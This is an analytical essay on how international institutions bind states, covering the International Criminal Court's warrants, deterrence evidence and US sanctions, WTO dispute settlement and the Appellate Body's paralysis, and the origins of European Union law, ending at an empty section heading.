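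Members did accept the American position on the crime of aggression. Under amendments agreed in 2010, the court cannot prosecute aggression committed by a non-member's nationals or on a non-member's territory. It can therefore charge Russian leaders with war crimes in Ukraine, but not with launching the invasion. In 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, agreed to set up a separate tribunal for that charge.

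American hostility to the court grew as it investigated Americans and US allies. Afghanistan is a member, and the prosecutor's investigation there extended to American personnel. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. Israel, like the United States, is not a member, but the court has accepted Palestine as one. According to DW, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, also regards the court as a threat to Americans who carry out immigration policy or strikes on suspected drug boats. A strike on a boat registered in a member state could fall within the court's jurisdiction.

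### Warrants that worked and warrants that did not

On 11 March 2025 Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte at Manila's airport on an ICC warrant, and a plane took him to the Netherlands the same day. The court had charged him with crimes against humanity over killings in his campaign against drugs. Duterte had taken the Philippines out of the court in 2019, after it began looking into the killings, but withdrawal is not retroactive, so the investigation continued (Quell 2026, *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*). In September 2026 Duterte was in detention awaiting trial, with opening statements scheduled for November.

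A change in domestic politics led to Duterte's arrest. The statute's rule on withdrawal had allowed the case to continue after the Philippines left the court, but his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had refused to cooperate while the two families were allies. Their alliance had collapsed by the time of the arrest, giving the government a reason to act on the case.

Several ICC members have failed to arrest leaders who were still in office. Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, faced warrants from 2009 over atrocities in Darfur, but visited Chad, Kenya, South Africa and Jordan, among other members. In 2015 a South African court ordered the government to keep him in the country while it considered his arrest, but the government let him fly home. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, made a state visit to Mongolia in September 2024, eighteen months after the ICC issued a warrant for him over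 the deportation of Ukrainian children. Mongolia, which lies between Russia and China, gets most of its fuel from Russia. Hungary received Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who was also under an ICC warrant, in April 2025 and announced during the visit that it would leave the court.

The ICC's judges found that South Africa, Mongolia and Hungary had all broken their duty to cooperate. The judges can report a breach to the Assembly of States Parties, where the court's members meet, or to the Security Council if it referred the case. The assembly can criticise a member that refuses to make an arrest, but the statute provides no fine or suspension for refusing. Governments can also obstruct a case by withholding evidence. The prosecutor dropped the charges against Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, in 2014 after complaining that his government had done this.

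### Does the court deter atrocities?

Few suspects reach The Hague, but the court may still save lives if the risk of prosecution makes leaders more careful. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, tested this with data from 1989 to 2011 on 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945 and on 264 rebel groups. Roughly half the data come from before the court existed. For each year, they recorded how many civilians the government or a rebel group had deliberately killed, according to media reports. They compared states that had ratified the Rome Statute with those that had not, controlling for factors including the type of government, whether a civil war was under way and how many civilians the rebels had killed.

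Governments that had ratified the Rome Statute killed about 47% fewer civilians than the model predicted for similar governments that had not. The court's activity also seemed to matter. One additional preliminary examination, investigation or arrest warrant a year, sustained over three years, was associated with a 43% fall in killings. Each step up a four-point scale of the strength of national laws against international crimes was associated with a 39% fall. Jo and Simmons interpret the link with national laws as complementarity, because states that ratified were more likely to reform their laws.

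The study proposes two explanations. Leaders may fear prosecution, or they may fear the other costs of being seen as criminals, such as losing foreign aid or support at home. Ratification was associated with larger reductions in killing where governments received more aid and where the number of human rights organisations was growing, which is consistent with the second explanation.

The results for rebels were weaker from the start, and Jo and Simmons (2017) weakened them further in a correction after another researcher found duplicate entries in the data. The original estimate was that a rise in court activity reduced killing by rebels by 17%. The corrected coefficient implies a reduction of about 11% and is only marginally significant. Ratification had seemed to make no difference to killing by rebels, but in the corrected results it is associated with an increase of about 70%, if the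 coefficient is converted in the same way. An active rebel group killed 83 civilians in an average year, compared with 34 for a government (excluding the Rwandan genocide), so in a country with an active rebellion, an increase of that size could outweigh the lives saved by the government's restraint.

The main objection to all these estimates is that states choose whether to join. A government that is becoming more liberal may both ratify the statute and stop killing civilians, so the court would appear to have caused changes that were already happening. Jo and Simmons tried to address this by matching states that ratified with similar ones that did not, and found much the same results. But they acknowledge that matching cannot account for differences that nobody has measured, and a government's private intentions are one example.

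Selection might also explain the odd result for rebels. Some governments may have joined because they faced especially brutal rebels and wanted the court to prosecute them. Uganda, for example, referred its own conflict with the Lord's Resistance Army to the court. Ratification would then be correlated with more killing by rebels without having caused it.

The estimate for court activity uses a worldwide count, which is the same for every country in a given year. This avoids the problem of who joins, but other global changes over the period could produce the same pattern. The study controls for the years before and after 2002 and finds no strong downward trend in battle deaths, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The evidence that the court restrains some governments is suggestive, but it comes from countries with a history of civil war, many of them poor, and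 offers little guidance on whether the court could deter a great power.

### Withdrawals and sanctions

Until 2025 only Burundi and the Philippines had left the court, both after it had begun to examine crimes on their territory. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, announced in 2025 that they would leave and accused the court of "selective justice". Most of the court's early investigations concerned Africa, though African governments had requested most of those. Niger formally left in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Niger becomes the third country to leave the International Criminal Court* (2026).

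Chad and Venezuela decided to leave the court in the summer of 2026, while the United States was pressing members to withdraw. Chad's foreign minister said that an American official had called on 23 July to ask the country to reconsider its membership, and Chad announced its withdrawal four days later. Venezuela announced its exit in August, during American-backed talks between its ruling party and the opposition. The court's investigation of Venezuelan security forces will continue. By then the court had also weakened its own position through a leadership crisis that ended in the removal of its chief prosecutor.

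Some governments have changed their minds about leaving the court. South Africa and Gambia both announced that they would leave and then stayed. Hungary's parliament voted to remain after an election brought in a new government. Withdrawal requires a year's notice, which gives governments time to reverse the decision. Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026) still put the membership at 125 in December.

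The United States began its campaign against the court by sanctioning more than a dozen people, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, under an executive order of February 2025. On 13 July 2026 Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle the court and offered other governments a choice of "sovereign states over globalism", as JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) reports. Only the court's members can legally dissolve it, but the United States can put pressure on them. The measures under consideration included pressure on states that work with the American military or rely on its protection, according to the Zoryan Institute's *Rubio's threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail*. On 22 September President Donald Trump called on all members to withdraw (Anderson, *The US campaign against the ICC is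 heating up*, 2026).

On 9 October the United States added the court itself to its main sanctions list. The measure blocks any assets the court has under American jurisdiction and bans Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury also issued four licences that permit certain transactions (Xinhua, *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court*, 2026). One allows, for 180 days, the dealings needed to keep the court running, and the others cover information technology, staff pensions and detainees. The 180-day licence expires on 7 April 2027, so reports give that as the date the sanctions take effect.

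The State Department presented the delay as time for members to make progress on American concerns. Rubio was blunter, saying in a statement, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC" (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). The court called the sanctions an assault on the rule of law and promised to continue its work. Three of its judges were already suing the American government over sanctions against them personally, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

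The pressure affected even the members' annual assembly. They had planned to hold it at the United Nations in New York, but moved it to The Hague and cut it from eleven days to eight. *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) explains that American sanctions covered some of the court's elected officials, some delegates faced visa restrictions, and many campaign groups could not enter the United States.

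The assembly opened on 30 November. That month, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, had called for the court to lose its jurisdiction over sitting heads of state. On 7 December, after a week of negotiations, the members unanimously adopted a resolution that reaffirmed the Rome Statute and did not grant the American demands. The resolution creates a contact group of up to eleven members, including the Netherlands, to try to get the sanctions lifted. The group will report every month and cannot make decisions for the other members. Kyra Wigard, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told Reuters that the resolution does not let the group agree to drop an investigation or rewrite the statute.

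Members could not have met the main American demand quickly even if they had wanted to, because limiting the court to members' nationals would require amending the article on jurisdiction. Members must adopt such an amendment by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote, and seven-eighths of them, or about 110 of the 125, must then ratify it. A year later it binds all members, including those that voted against it, though a member that rejects it may leave at once. This is pooling in the strict sense, but the threshold is so high that a small minority can block any change.

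Meanwhile, the court's judges have closed the part of the Afghanistan investigation that could have examined American troops, Reuters reports. This makes the court less of a threat to Americans in at least one case.

### Authority over a power that never consented

The court's claim to jurisdiction over Americans rests on the consent of the countries where the alleged crimes took place. This is a respectable legal basis, at least for people below the rank of head of state, but it leaves the members to deal with the consequences of a dispute with a country that has no obligations to the court. Because the United States has never had a vote or a seat to lose, the members cannot threaten it with any penalty under the treaty.

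The United States, by contrast, has a great deal to threaten them with. The aid result in Jo and Simmons's study suggests the court has most influence over governments that depend on outsiders. Those governments are also the easiest for a great power to pull away from the court, and Chad announced its withdrawal within days of a phone call. Iva Vukušić, a researcher at Utrecht University, asked of the members, "Are they willing to defend it if it costs them something real?" Most have been willing so far, but they will not face the heaviest consequences until April 2027.

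The negotiators in Rome could have avoided much of this conflict by exempting non-members' nationals, as members later did for aggression. Any government could then have protected its own officials from prosecution by staying out, except where the Security Council intervened. Because the negotiators did not include this exemption, the court has been able to issue warrants against Putin and Netanyahu, but neither has stood trial.

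A court for catastrophic risks would have even fewer opportunities to act than the ICC. Without a Security Council referral, the ICC has jurisdiction over a non-member's citizens only if the crime is linked to a member's territory, and it can try them only if a government arrests them and hands them over. A dangerous weapons or research programme inside a great power might meet neither condition until it had caused harm. Proposals to make creating extinction risk an international crime would face the same difficulty unless the great powers agreed to join.

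## The world trade system and its disputes

The members of the International Criminal Court cannot fine or suspend a state that ignores the court's judges. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, if a member loses a dispute and keeps the offending policy, the winner can get permission to penalize it by raising tariffs on its exports, or even by no longer protecting its patents and copyrights. Between 1995 and 2019, the loser could not block the ruling. The United States and China, which both stayed out of the criminal court, accepted these terms. But the WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, because the United States has blocked every appointment to it.

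### An agreement without an organisation

In the Atlantic Charter of August 1941, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised all states access "on equal terms" to the world's trade and raw materials. *A WTO without the United States?* (2026) points out that the aims of the postwar trade system closely matched that promise. Governments planned an International Trade Organization with a very wide remit. Its charter included a chapter on restrictive business practices, such as a company's refusal to sell, according to *It's the End of the World (TO) as We Know it* (2026). More than 50 governments signed the charter in Havana in March 1948, but the US Congress never approved it, and the Truman administration stopped seeking approval in 1950.

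That left the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries had concluded in October 1947 as a stopgap. The American president could accept it under an existing law on tariff deals, without a vote in the Senate. GATT applied provisionally for the next 47 years.

Each party to GATT committed to maximum tariffs on a list of goods. It also had to treat its trading partners equally, a rule called most-favoured-nation treatment. If Japan cuts its tariff on French wine from 20% to 10%, it must also charge 10% on wine from Chile and every other member. Another rule, national treatment, forbids governments to tax or regulate imports more harshly than domestic goods once the imports have cleared customs. The rules have exceptions for free trade areas, public health, conservation and national security, among others.

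Equal treatment spreads the benefits of a bargain between two large economies to countries with little to offer in return. It also means a government that raises a tariff above its limit breaks a promise to every member.

### How the loser lost its veto

Under GATT, a panel of experts could hear a complaint, but its report had no legal force until the members adopted it by consensus. The losing state was one of those members, so it could block the report. The state accused could also stop the panel from being set up. GATT's members authorised retaliation only once, in 1952, when they let the Netherlands limit imports of American wheat flour in response to American quotas on dairy products. The Dutch never used the right.

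The system still worked tolerably well. *It's the End of the World (TO) as We Know it* attributes this to the Cold War, when GATT was partly a security bargain and its powerful members did not want to weaken their alliance by abusing their position.

The WTO replaced this arrangement on 1 January 1995. A panel report now stood unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. According to Foreign Press' *Why the WTO Is Struggling to Adapt*, the United States had pushed hardest for binding rulings, partly because European governments had blocked reports against their farm subsidies. In return, other governments wanted limits on Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, under which the United States had been deciding for itself whether others traded unfairly and punishing those it thought did. The new rules required every member to bring such complaints to the WTO.

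Dispute settlement was mainly delegation, since the members let independent adjudicators decide who was right rather than voting on it themselves. They also took away the losing side's power to veto a ruling. New trade rules still needed consensus in practice.

A dispute begins with consultations, which last up to 60 days. If these fail, the complaining state can ask for a panel, normally of three trade specialists. The other side can block the first request but not a second. Kucik (2020), in *The Crisis in Geneva*, found that panels issue reports in only about half of all disputes. The two sides settle about another quarter, and the complainant drops the rest.

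Either side could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. Three of its seven members, who served four-year terms, heard each case and were supposed to finish within 90 days. A state that lost then had a "reasonable period", usually no more than fifteen months, to change its policy. If the two sides disagreed about whether it had done enough, a compliance panel decided.

If the losing government does not comply, it can offer compensation, typically lower tariffs on other goods. If the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, and arbitrators settle any dispute over the amount. Retaliation may not exceed the harm the winner is suffering, and should normally affect the same area of trade. It does not make up for past losses, so a government that drags out a case for years usually faces no penalty for the delay.

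### Brazil against American cotton

Brazil's complaint about American cotton subsidies went through all of these stages. Schnepf (2011), in *Brazil's WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program*, calculates that the United States spent an average of $3.4 billion a year on cotton growers from 2000 to 2010, while the crop was worth $4.3 billion at harvest. In the 2002 fiscal year, the subsidies came to $5.1 billion, more than the crop's value of $2.9 billion. Some of the payments rose when prices fell, which encouraged farmers to keep planting when the market already had too much cotton. The American share of world cotton exports grew from about 25% in the 1990s to more than 37%.

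Brazil began the case in 2002. In September 2004 a panel found that the price-linked payments were depressing world prices. It also found that two kinds of support were illegal export subsidies: payments to exporters who bought American cotton, and cheap government guarantees on loans to foreign buyers of American crops. The Appellate Body largely agreed in 2005. The United States raised the fees for its guarantees that year and ended the payments to exporters in August 2006, but kept the price-linked payments. A compliance panel ruled in Brazil's favour in December 2007, and the United States lost its appeal in June 2008.

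Brazil had asked to retaliate by $3 billion. In August 2009 the arbitrators allowed a fixed $147.3 million a year for the cotton payments, plus an amount for the loan guarantees that varied with their use. The total was $829.3 million on 2008 figures.

Collecting this in tariffs would have hurt Brazil, whose factories depended on American parts and materials. The arbitrators therefore let it retaliate against American services and intellectual property for the amount above a threshold. That amount came to $268.3 million. Brazil planned to begin on 6 April 2010. The threat led the United States to agree that month to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and Brazil suspended its retaliation.

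The payments equaled about 4% of what the United States had been spending on its own cotton growers. They had reached nearly $496 million when they stopped in October 2013, according to a later report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. In October 2014 the United States agreed to pay a final $300 million. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), a campaign group, notes that the United States already owed $147 million of this for the missed year. Brazil ended the case and promised not to challenge American cotton support again while the farm law of 2014 was in force.

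That law had removed cotton from the main price and income support programmes and offered growers subsidised insurance instead. The Congressional Research Service called the changes substantive, but Krzysztof Pelc, a political scientist at McGill University, called them cosmetic in Good Authority's *Why the deal to pay Brazil $300 million*. He argued that the new scheme was just as expensive and that the United States had bought its way out of a violation. Pelc's view looks better in hindsight, because Congress made cotton eligible for price support again in 2018.

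The settlement did nothing for other cotton exporters. More than 10 million people in Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali relied on income from cotton, according to Pelc, and they still had to compete with subsidised American growers. The WTO has no public prosecutor, so once Brazil was satisfied, nobody else pursued the case. When enforcement relies on the injured party, two governments can settle a dispute while the disputed policy continues to harm other countries.

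### What the United States lost and what it paid

The forum essay *What if states don’t listen?* argues that great powers respect WTO rulings. As evidence, it states that the United States has lost nearly half of its cases and China a third, and that the United States has "dished out billions of dollars to small countries".

The United States loses far more often than that when a case against it reaches a ruling. *U.S. "Wins" and "Losses" in WTO Disputes* (2020) counted 84 adopted rulings in cases against the United States, including disputes over compliance, and found at least one violation in 72 of them, or 86%. The United States also usually won when it was the complainant, succeeding on at least one point in 51 of 56 cases. Public Citizen (2019), an American campaign group, counted differently and got similar results, with 71 losses and 8 wins for the United States as defendant.

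The essay's figures make more sense as a share of all complaints, including those that never reached a ruling. Kucik's data imply that the United States lost about 69 of 154 complaints, or 45%, and China about 17 of 44, or 38%. These figures are rough because the rulings cover a slightly shorter period than the complaints.

None of this shows that the WTO is biased against the United States. Defending governments lose about nine times in ten, whoever they are, because complainants choose cases they expect to win. Kucik notes that governments introduced more than 10,000 discriminatory trade policies in a decade and faced only 210 disputes. A loss can also be minor, since a defendant counts as losing even if only one of perhaps ten claims against it succeeds.

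A WTO ruling does not order a state to pay damages. In the cotton dispute, the United States paid Brazil, one of the world's largest economies, about $800 million in total as a negotiated substitute for retaliation. Awards worth billions of dollars are mostly rights to retaliate, and the largest were in disputes between very large economies. In the long dispute over aircraft subsidies, arbitrators let the United States impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European exports a year and the European Union on $4 billion of American goods (JURIST, *EU can impose tariffs on $4B of US imports in Boeing case*, 2020).

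Antigua and Barbuda is a better test of how small countries fare. It complained in 2003 that the United States was shutting out its online gambling companies, and it won. Tariffs on American goods would mostly have raised prices for Antiguans, so it got permission to suspend $21 million a year in American intellectual property rights. It has never done so, and by January 2025 had received no money, according to the Jamaica Observer (2025). Its ambassador put the country's losses at $315 million by 2018, more than a quarter of its annual output. American officials replied that they had made repeated offers and that Antigua's demands were extreme.

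The United States meanwhile began withdrawing its promise to open its gambling market and negotiated compensation with other members. The Congressional Research Service's *WTO Dispute Settlement* reported that those deals would not take effect until the United States had settled with Antigua.

How often members comply with rulings depends on whether late compliance counts. In Kucik's data on rulings up to 2011, the United States eventually changed its policy in 27 of the 46 disputes it lost, but met the deadline in only 19. The average rate of eventual compliance was similar for all members, at 61%, and lower for the European Union, at 47%. Some cases go on for decades. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative was still reporting on its progress in a steel dispute that Japan won in 2001.

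A compliance rate of about 60% is still an achievement, because in these cases a government had adopted a policy it wanted and defended it to the end of the dispute. The rate supports a weaker version of the essay's claim. Great powers have let outsiders rule against them many times and have often changed their laws afterwards, though less reliably when the industry concerned was powerful at home or the complainant was too small to hurt them.

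### Does membership increase trade?

A trade agreement is effective if its members trade more than they would have without it. Economists usually test this with a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. They then check whether pairs of members trade more than the model predicts:

log(trade) = γ₁ × (both are members) + γ₂ × (only one is a member) + other factors

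Each term in brackets equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. If γ₁ is 0.21, for example, joint membership is associated with about 23% more trade, because e^0.21 is about 1.23.

*Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?* (Rose 2004) applied this method to 175 countries over more than 50 years and found little evidence that members traded differently from non-members. A separate scheme, under which rich countries charge lower tariffs on imports from poor ones, seemed to have a strong effect on trade.

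Subramanian and Wei (2005), in *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly But Unevenly*, replied that an average over all members conceals the effect. Rich countries had negotiated large tariff cuts with one another, while most developing countries had joined without cutting much. Subramanian and Wei found a large increase in trade for industrial countries, more trade where both partners had opened their markets than where only one had, and no increase in sectors that governments had kept protected. These results are consistent with the tariff cuts, rather than membership itself, being responsible.

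In *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?*, another reply to Rose's paper, Tomz, Goldstein and Rivers (2007) argued that many colonies, newly independent states and provisional members had GATT's rights and duties without formally belonging to it. Rose had classed them as outsiders, so he was partly comparing participants with other participants. Once Tomz and colleagues reclassified them, GATT appeared to have increased trade substantially.

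Campos, Larch and colleagues (2025), in *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers. On average, trade was 23% higher between two WTO members and 14% higher between a member and an outsider. The individual coefficients ranged from −5.67 to 8.01, so the results depend heavily on the method. One of the most important choices is whether to include domestic trade, which allows researchers to see firms switching from domestic to foreign customers. Allowing for this and other features of the studies raised the average effect to about 50%. Campos and colleagues also ran their own models on nine databases and found that trade between members was 38% to 54% higher, with larger effects for farm and manufactured goods than for services.

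New members often have to make large reforms as a condition of entry, so some of their opening to trade is an effect of the treaty, though, as with other treaties, a government that joins may have been moving in that direction anyway. Rose's original result now looks like an outlier, and the evidence that the WTO is effective is stronger than for most treaties.

It is harder to show that the disputes contribute to this. Kucik reports that imports of the disputed product do not, on average, rise after a case ends. The courts may matter mostly because they deter governments from breaking the rules, but Kucik says researchers know little about this effect.

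### How one member disabled the Appellate Body

The negotiators of 1994 removed the losing party's power to veto a ruling. But they required ordinary consensus to appoint members of the Appellate Body, so any WTO member can block an appointment by objecting.

The Obama administration used this power to block the reappointment of individual members, whose seats others later filled. The first Trump administration blocked all appointments and reappointments. As terms expired, the Appellate Body shrank, and on 11 December 2019 it fell below the three members it needed to hear a case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. The last member left in November 2020. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

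The main American complaint is that the Appellate Body invented obligations that governments had never agreed to. Many examples concern anti-dumping duties, which a country may impose on foreign goods sold below their normal value. To calculate these duties, American officials used a method called zeroing. If an exporter makes one sale at $10 below normal value and another at $10 above it, the average difference is zero. Zeroing counts the second difference as zero, which gives an average of $5 of dumping per sale. Other members challenged the practice sixteen times and won almost every case. The United States maintains that it never gave up zeroing in the negotiations that created the WTO.

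The United States also objects, in USTR's *U.S. Trade Representative Report on the WTO Appellate Body*, that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline and let former members finish cases after their terms had ended. Another complaint is that the Appellate Body treats its rulings as precedent. Each ruling is supposed to settle only the dispute at hand, but in its 2008 report on a zeroing case brought by Mexico, the Appellate Body said panels should follow its earlier decisions unless they had "cogent reasons" not to.

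Kucik's figures lend this some support. In 94 reports from 1995 to 2015, the Appellate Body referred to earlier rulings almost 5,600 times, and about 10% of its uses of precedent extended an old interpretation to something new. American compliance fell from 65% before the Mexican case to 46% after it. But the later period also included a run of zeroing cases the United States was particularly unwilling to accept, so the emphasis on precedent may not have caused the decline. Extending earlier rulings is also a normal part of a court's work, so it does not prove that the judges exceeded their powers.

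Defenders of the Appellate Body reply that the treaties are often vague, sometimes on purpose, and that traders benefit when similar cases have similar outcomes. *U.S. "Wins" and "Losses" in WTO Disputes* found no case in which the Appellate Body found a violation after a panel had completely cleared a government. It found several cases of the reverse, including one in which the United States was the defendant. The other members also argue that the rules oblige them to fill vacancies as they arise, regardless of any reforms under discussion.

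The American complaint does point to a weakness in the design. WTO members created a powerful court without an effective legislature to correct its rulings. In a democracy, the legislature can rewrite a law that judges have misread. WTO members can in theory correct an interpretation by a three-quarters vote, but they have never done so, and they rarely agree on new rules by consensus. A government that disliked a line of rulings could therefore only accept them or attack the court, which the United States was strong enough to do.

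### Appeals that nobody hears

Because the Appellate Body has no members, a government that loses a case can again block the ruling. A panel report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and with no one to hear the appeal, it can stay pending indefinitely. Indonesia appealed in this way in December 2022, after the European Union won a case against Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. The United States did the same in January 2023. The month before, panels had ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs and rejected its argument that only it could judge its own national security.

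Some members have created a substitute appeals process, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began in 2020. Participants agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. They include the European Union, China, Japan, Canada and Brazil. Arbitrators issued the first award in December 2022, in a dispute over Colombian duties on European frozen fries. The United States has not joined, so members with complaints against it cannot use the arrangement.

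Talks on restoring the full system have gone badly. In June 2022 the members set a deadline of 2024. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records that Marco Molina, the Guatemalan diplomat coordinating the talks, produced a draft text in February 2024 and lost his job a week later. The deadline passed, and *TIMELINE* reports no known movement since. By September 2026 the members had agreed that they needed to relearn the system's history. One idea they discussed in October was to make panel reports final, which would abolish appeals so that they could no longer be used to block rulings.

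Wider reform is also stuck. Ministers from the WTO's 166 members met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 and, as Levinson (2026) put it, "failed to reach agreements on much of anything". Ambassadors now lead talks on four subjects: decision-making, development, unfair competition, and basic principles such as equal treatment. The WTO (2026) described their October session as a shift towards more substantive discussion. An expert quoted in Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) called the ambassadors' reports "soul destroying". Members are aiming for some kind of result at their next ministerial conference, in 2028. Most want to keep making decisions by consensus, though the talks cover that too.

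### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs of at least 10% on goods from almost every country, with much higher rates for some. Officials based the higher rates on each country's trade surplus with the United States. Bruegel (2025), a think tank in Brussels, points out that they left out services, in which the United States has a persistent surplus. *The World Trade Organization After Trump* (Howse, 2026) cites the economist Richard Baldwin's judgment that the tariffs violate both of GATT's central promises, equal treatment and limits on tariff rates.

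China and Canada retaliated without waiting for a ruling, but most governments negotiated. Japan, for example, agreed to open its market further and invest heavily in the United States in return for a cut in the US tariff rate on its goods from 25% to 15%. A partner that lowers its tariffs only for American goods, outside a proper free trade agreement, also breaks the rule on equal treatment.

Few governments relied on the WTO, understandably, since Brazil had needed seven years to win the right to retaliate over cotton even with a working Appellate Body. The constraint on the administration came from a domestic court. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the broadest tariffs did not authorise them. The administration then turned to other laws, including Section 301, whose use the 1995 bargain was meant to restrain.

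The United States has not left the WTO, though it could leave with six months' notice. *The World Trade Organization at a Crossroads* reports that it suspended its annual contribution of $29 million in September 2025, then quietly paid in late October. Howse recalls that the United States threatened to leave GATT in the 1950s, and that the system survived.

On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). American officials said they had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019 and could not accept the body operating fully while members were still discussing reform.

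At the same meeting Brazil asked for a panel to rule on two new American duties under Section 301, one of 25% on most Brazilian exports and another of 12.5% over alleged forced labour. The United States blocked the request, which it can do only once. If Brazil asks again, the panel will go ahead, but if the United States loses, it can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

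## From coal and steel to the European Union

The European Union (EU) has a court, like the WTO, but also an effective legislature. Its 27 members make most of its laws by votes that bind the losing side, and national judges must apply those laws even if their own parliament has passed a contrary one. No other group of states has pooled as much authority. But pooling it took decades, and each member still has a veto over foreign policy, tax and the EU's long-term budget.

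### The High Authority

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority. Both countries needed these materials to make weapons. The plan was meant to make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible", according to the text reproduced in the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*. Schuman presented it as a first step towards a European federation. Much of the thinking came from Jean Monnet, a French planning official. CVCE's *The Schuman Declaration* reports that the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, emphasised Monnet's role in a telegram three days after the proposal.

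Both countries also had more immediate motives. French steelmakers needed German coal, and France could not expect Allied control of the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, to last. West Germany was still under occupation, so it gave up powers it did not fully have and gained equal status in return.

Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined France and West Germany in signing a treaty in Paris in April 1951. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (CVCE, 1951) gave the High Authority nine members, who decided by majority and could not take instructions from any government. Their decisions were binding. They could tax coal and steel producers at up to 1% of the average value of their output, or more if two-thirds of the governments agreed. They could also demand information from companies and send people to check it. A company that evaded these duties or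 lied faced a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the violation continued.

Companies and governments could challenge the High Authority in a new Court of Justice, and an assembly of national parliamentarians could dismiss all nine of the Authority's members by a two-thirds vote.

The High Authority was mainly an example of delegation, although Schuman spoke of "pooling" production. The six governments pooled sovereignty in the strict sense in the Council, where their ministers had to approve some of the High Authority's actions. Four votes were usually enough, provided they included a country that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value. In practice that meant France or West Germany, so the smaller members could not outvote both.

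The High Authority was weaker in practice than its powers suggest. In 1959, when mines could not sell all their coal, it asked the ministers to declare a crisis so that it could impose production quotas, but they refused.

The Community probably did not make war materially impossible either, since a government determined to fight could have taken back its own mines. France and Germany have not fought since, but they also faced a common Soviet threat and, from 1955, both belonged to NATO, an American-led alliance.

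### The European army

The same six states soon tried to pool their armies as they had pooled coal and steel. After the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States wanted West German troops to help defend Europe. France, which did not want a German national army, proposed a European one. In May 1952 the six signed a treaty to create a European Defence Community, which was to have a common budget and institutions similar to those for coal and steel.

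West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the European Defence Community treaty. But on 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to set it aside without a full debate. Some deputies objected to giving up the French army and others to rearming Germans in any form. The Korean War had ended and Stalin had died, so the treaty also seemed less urgent than in 1950. West Germany joined NATO the next year with its own army.

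### How European law became supreme

The six returned to economics. In 1957 they signed the Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community, alongside a separate treaty on nuclear energy. A new Commission, independent of the governments, would propose laws, but ministers would usually decide on them. The Court of Justice served all the communities. (The European Court of Human Rights is not part of the EU.)

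The Court's most important early case concerned a customs duty. Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, imported a West German chemical used in adhesives, and Dutch customs charged it a duty of 8% instead of the earlier 3%. The Treaty of Rome forbade members to raise duties on each other's goods, but the Dutch, Belgian and West German governments argued that a private company could not rely on this rule in a national court. In 1963 the Court ruled that it could, establishing the principle of direct effect.

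The next year, in *Costa v ENEL*, the Court of Justice ruled that European law takes precedence over any national law that conflicts with it, a principle called supremacy. Flaminio Costa, a lawyer in Milan, had refused to pay a small electricity bill in protest at Italy's nationalisation of the industry. Italy's constitutional court had held that the nationalisation law prevailed because it was newer than the treaty. The Court of Justice disagreed, reasoning that the treaty would then mean something different in each country.

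The two rulings let any company or citizen with something at stake enforce European law by suing in a national court. Under an ordinary treaty, another government has to complain about a breach, and it may stay quiet to preserve good relations. A national judge who is unsure of European law can refer the question to the Court of Justice and then apply its answer, so a government that ignores the result is defying its own courts.

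Since 1993 the Court has also been able to fine member states. In 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary body for judges, and the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. Such a fine is a much stronger penalty than the WTO's permission to retaliate, but it works partly because the fined state also receives EU money.

National courts have never fully accepted the supremacy of EU law. Germany's constitutional court claims the right to decide whether EU institutions have exceeded the powers Germany gave them. In 2020 it refused to follow a Court of Justice ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The two sides avoided a lasting crisis, but they did not settle who has the final word.

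### Who can outvote whom

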